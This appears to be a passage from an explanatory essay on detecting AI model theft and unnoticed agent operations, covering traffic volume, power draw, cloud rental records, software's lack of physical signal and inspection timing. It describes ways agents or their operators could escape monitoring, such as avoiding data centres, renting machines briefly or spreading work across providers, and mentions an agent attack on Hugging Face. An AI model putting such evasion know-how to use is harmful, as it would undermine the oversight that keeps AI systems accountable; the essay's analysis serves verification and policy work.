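Traffic volume is more useful for detecting the theft of a large model than for detecting a harmful tool call. Copying a terabyte of model files over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes more than two hours, and a transfer that long to an unfamiliar address would stand out. A tool call that empties a bank account might use less data than a photograph.

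Monitoring at data centres is less effective because small models can run on a laptop or desktop computer, which uses no more electricity than many household appliances. Small models are generally less capable than the largest ones but can still handle many tasks. Daley points out that more efficient methods also increase what a given amount of computing can achieve, so any fixed threshold will gradually go out of date.

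Avoiding data centres limits how many agents a person can run unnoticed. If each copy of an agent needs a computer that draws 500 watts, a thousand copies would draw half a megawatt. The power company might ask questions about that much demand from one building, and buying the machines would leave a trail of payments. Hardware monitoring is therefore better suited to finding large groups of agents than single ones.

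Someone can rent a thousand machines for an hour without buying any hardware. The data centre is still easy to find, but it may serve thousands of other customers, so the useful evidence is the cloud company's record of who rented what. That record may name a reseller, a shell company or the victim of a stolen account. If the customer has spread the work across several cloud companies or countries, someone has to combine the records. Daley describes this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster.

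### Does software leave nothing to observe?

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* states that "Software leaves nothing to weigh or count". It contrasts AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. A model's files offer no comparable signal of what the model will do.

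The claim is close to the truth for a model that nobody is running. Such a model can sit on a drive in a desk drawer, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. The claim is also strong for a model's future behaviour. Even inspectors with full access to the files couldn't reliably predict what the model would do, because researchers don't yet understand these systems well enough.

Evidence visible from outside is much weaker for a model in use. The same article says that computing resources leave a measurable footprint, and suggests monitoring them the way inspectors now monitor nuclear material. This footprint shows how much computing takes place and where, which helps with large operations, but it shows little about the computing's purpose, just as a radar image of a tanker doesn't show whose oil is on board.

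The claim fails most clearly when an agent acts on somebody else's computer, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, which left a detailed log. Such a log is probably the closest equivalent to radar for agents, because the agents' operator doesn't control it. But this log covers only one victim's systems and, like the images of the Oxis, didn't show who the other party was.

Even good evidence may come too late. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who said that verification should detect a serious violation "in time to respond effectively". Monthly inspections of a data centre might meet that standard for a training run that lasts several months, but an agent could start and finish its work within hours, between inspections.
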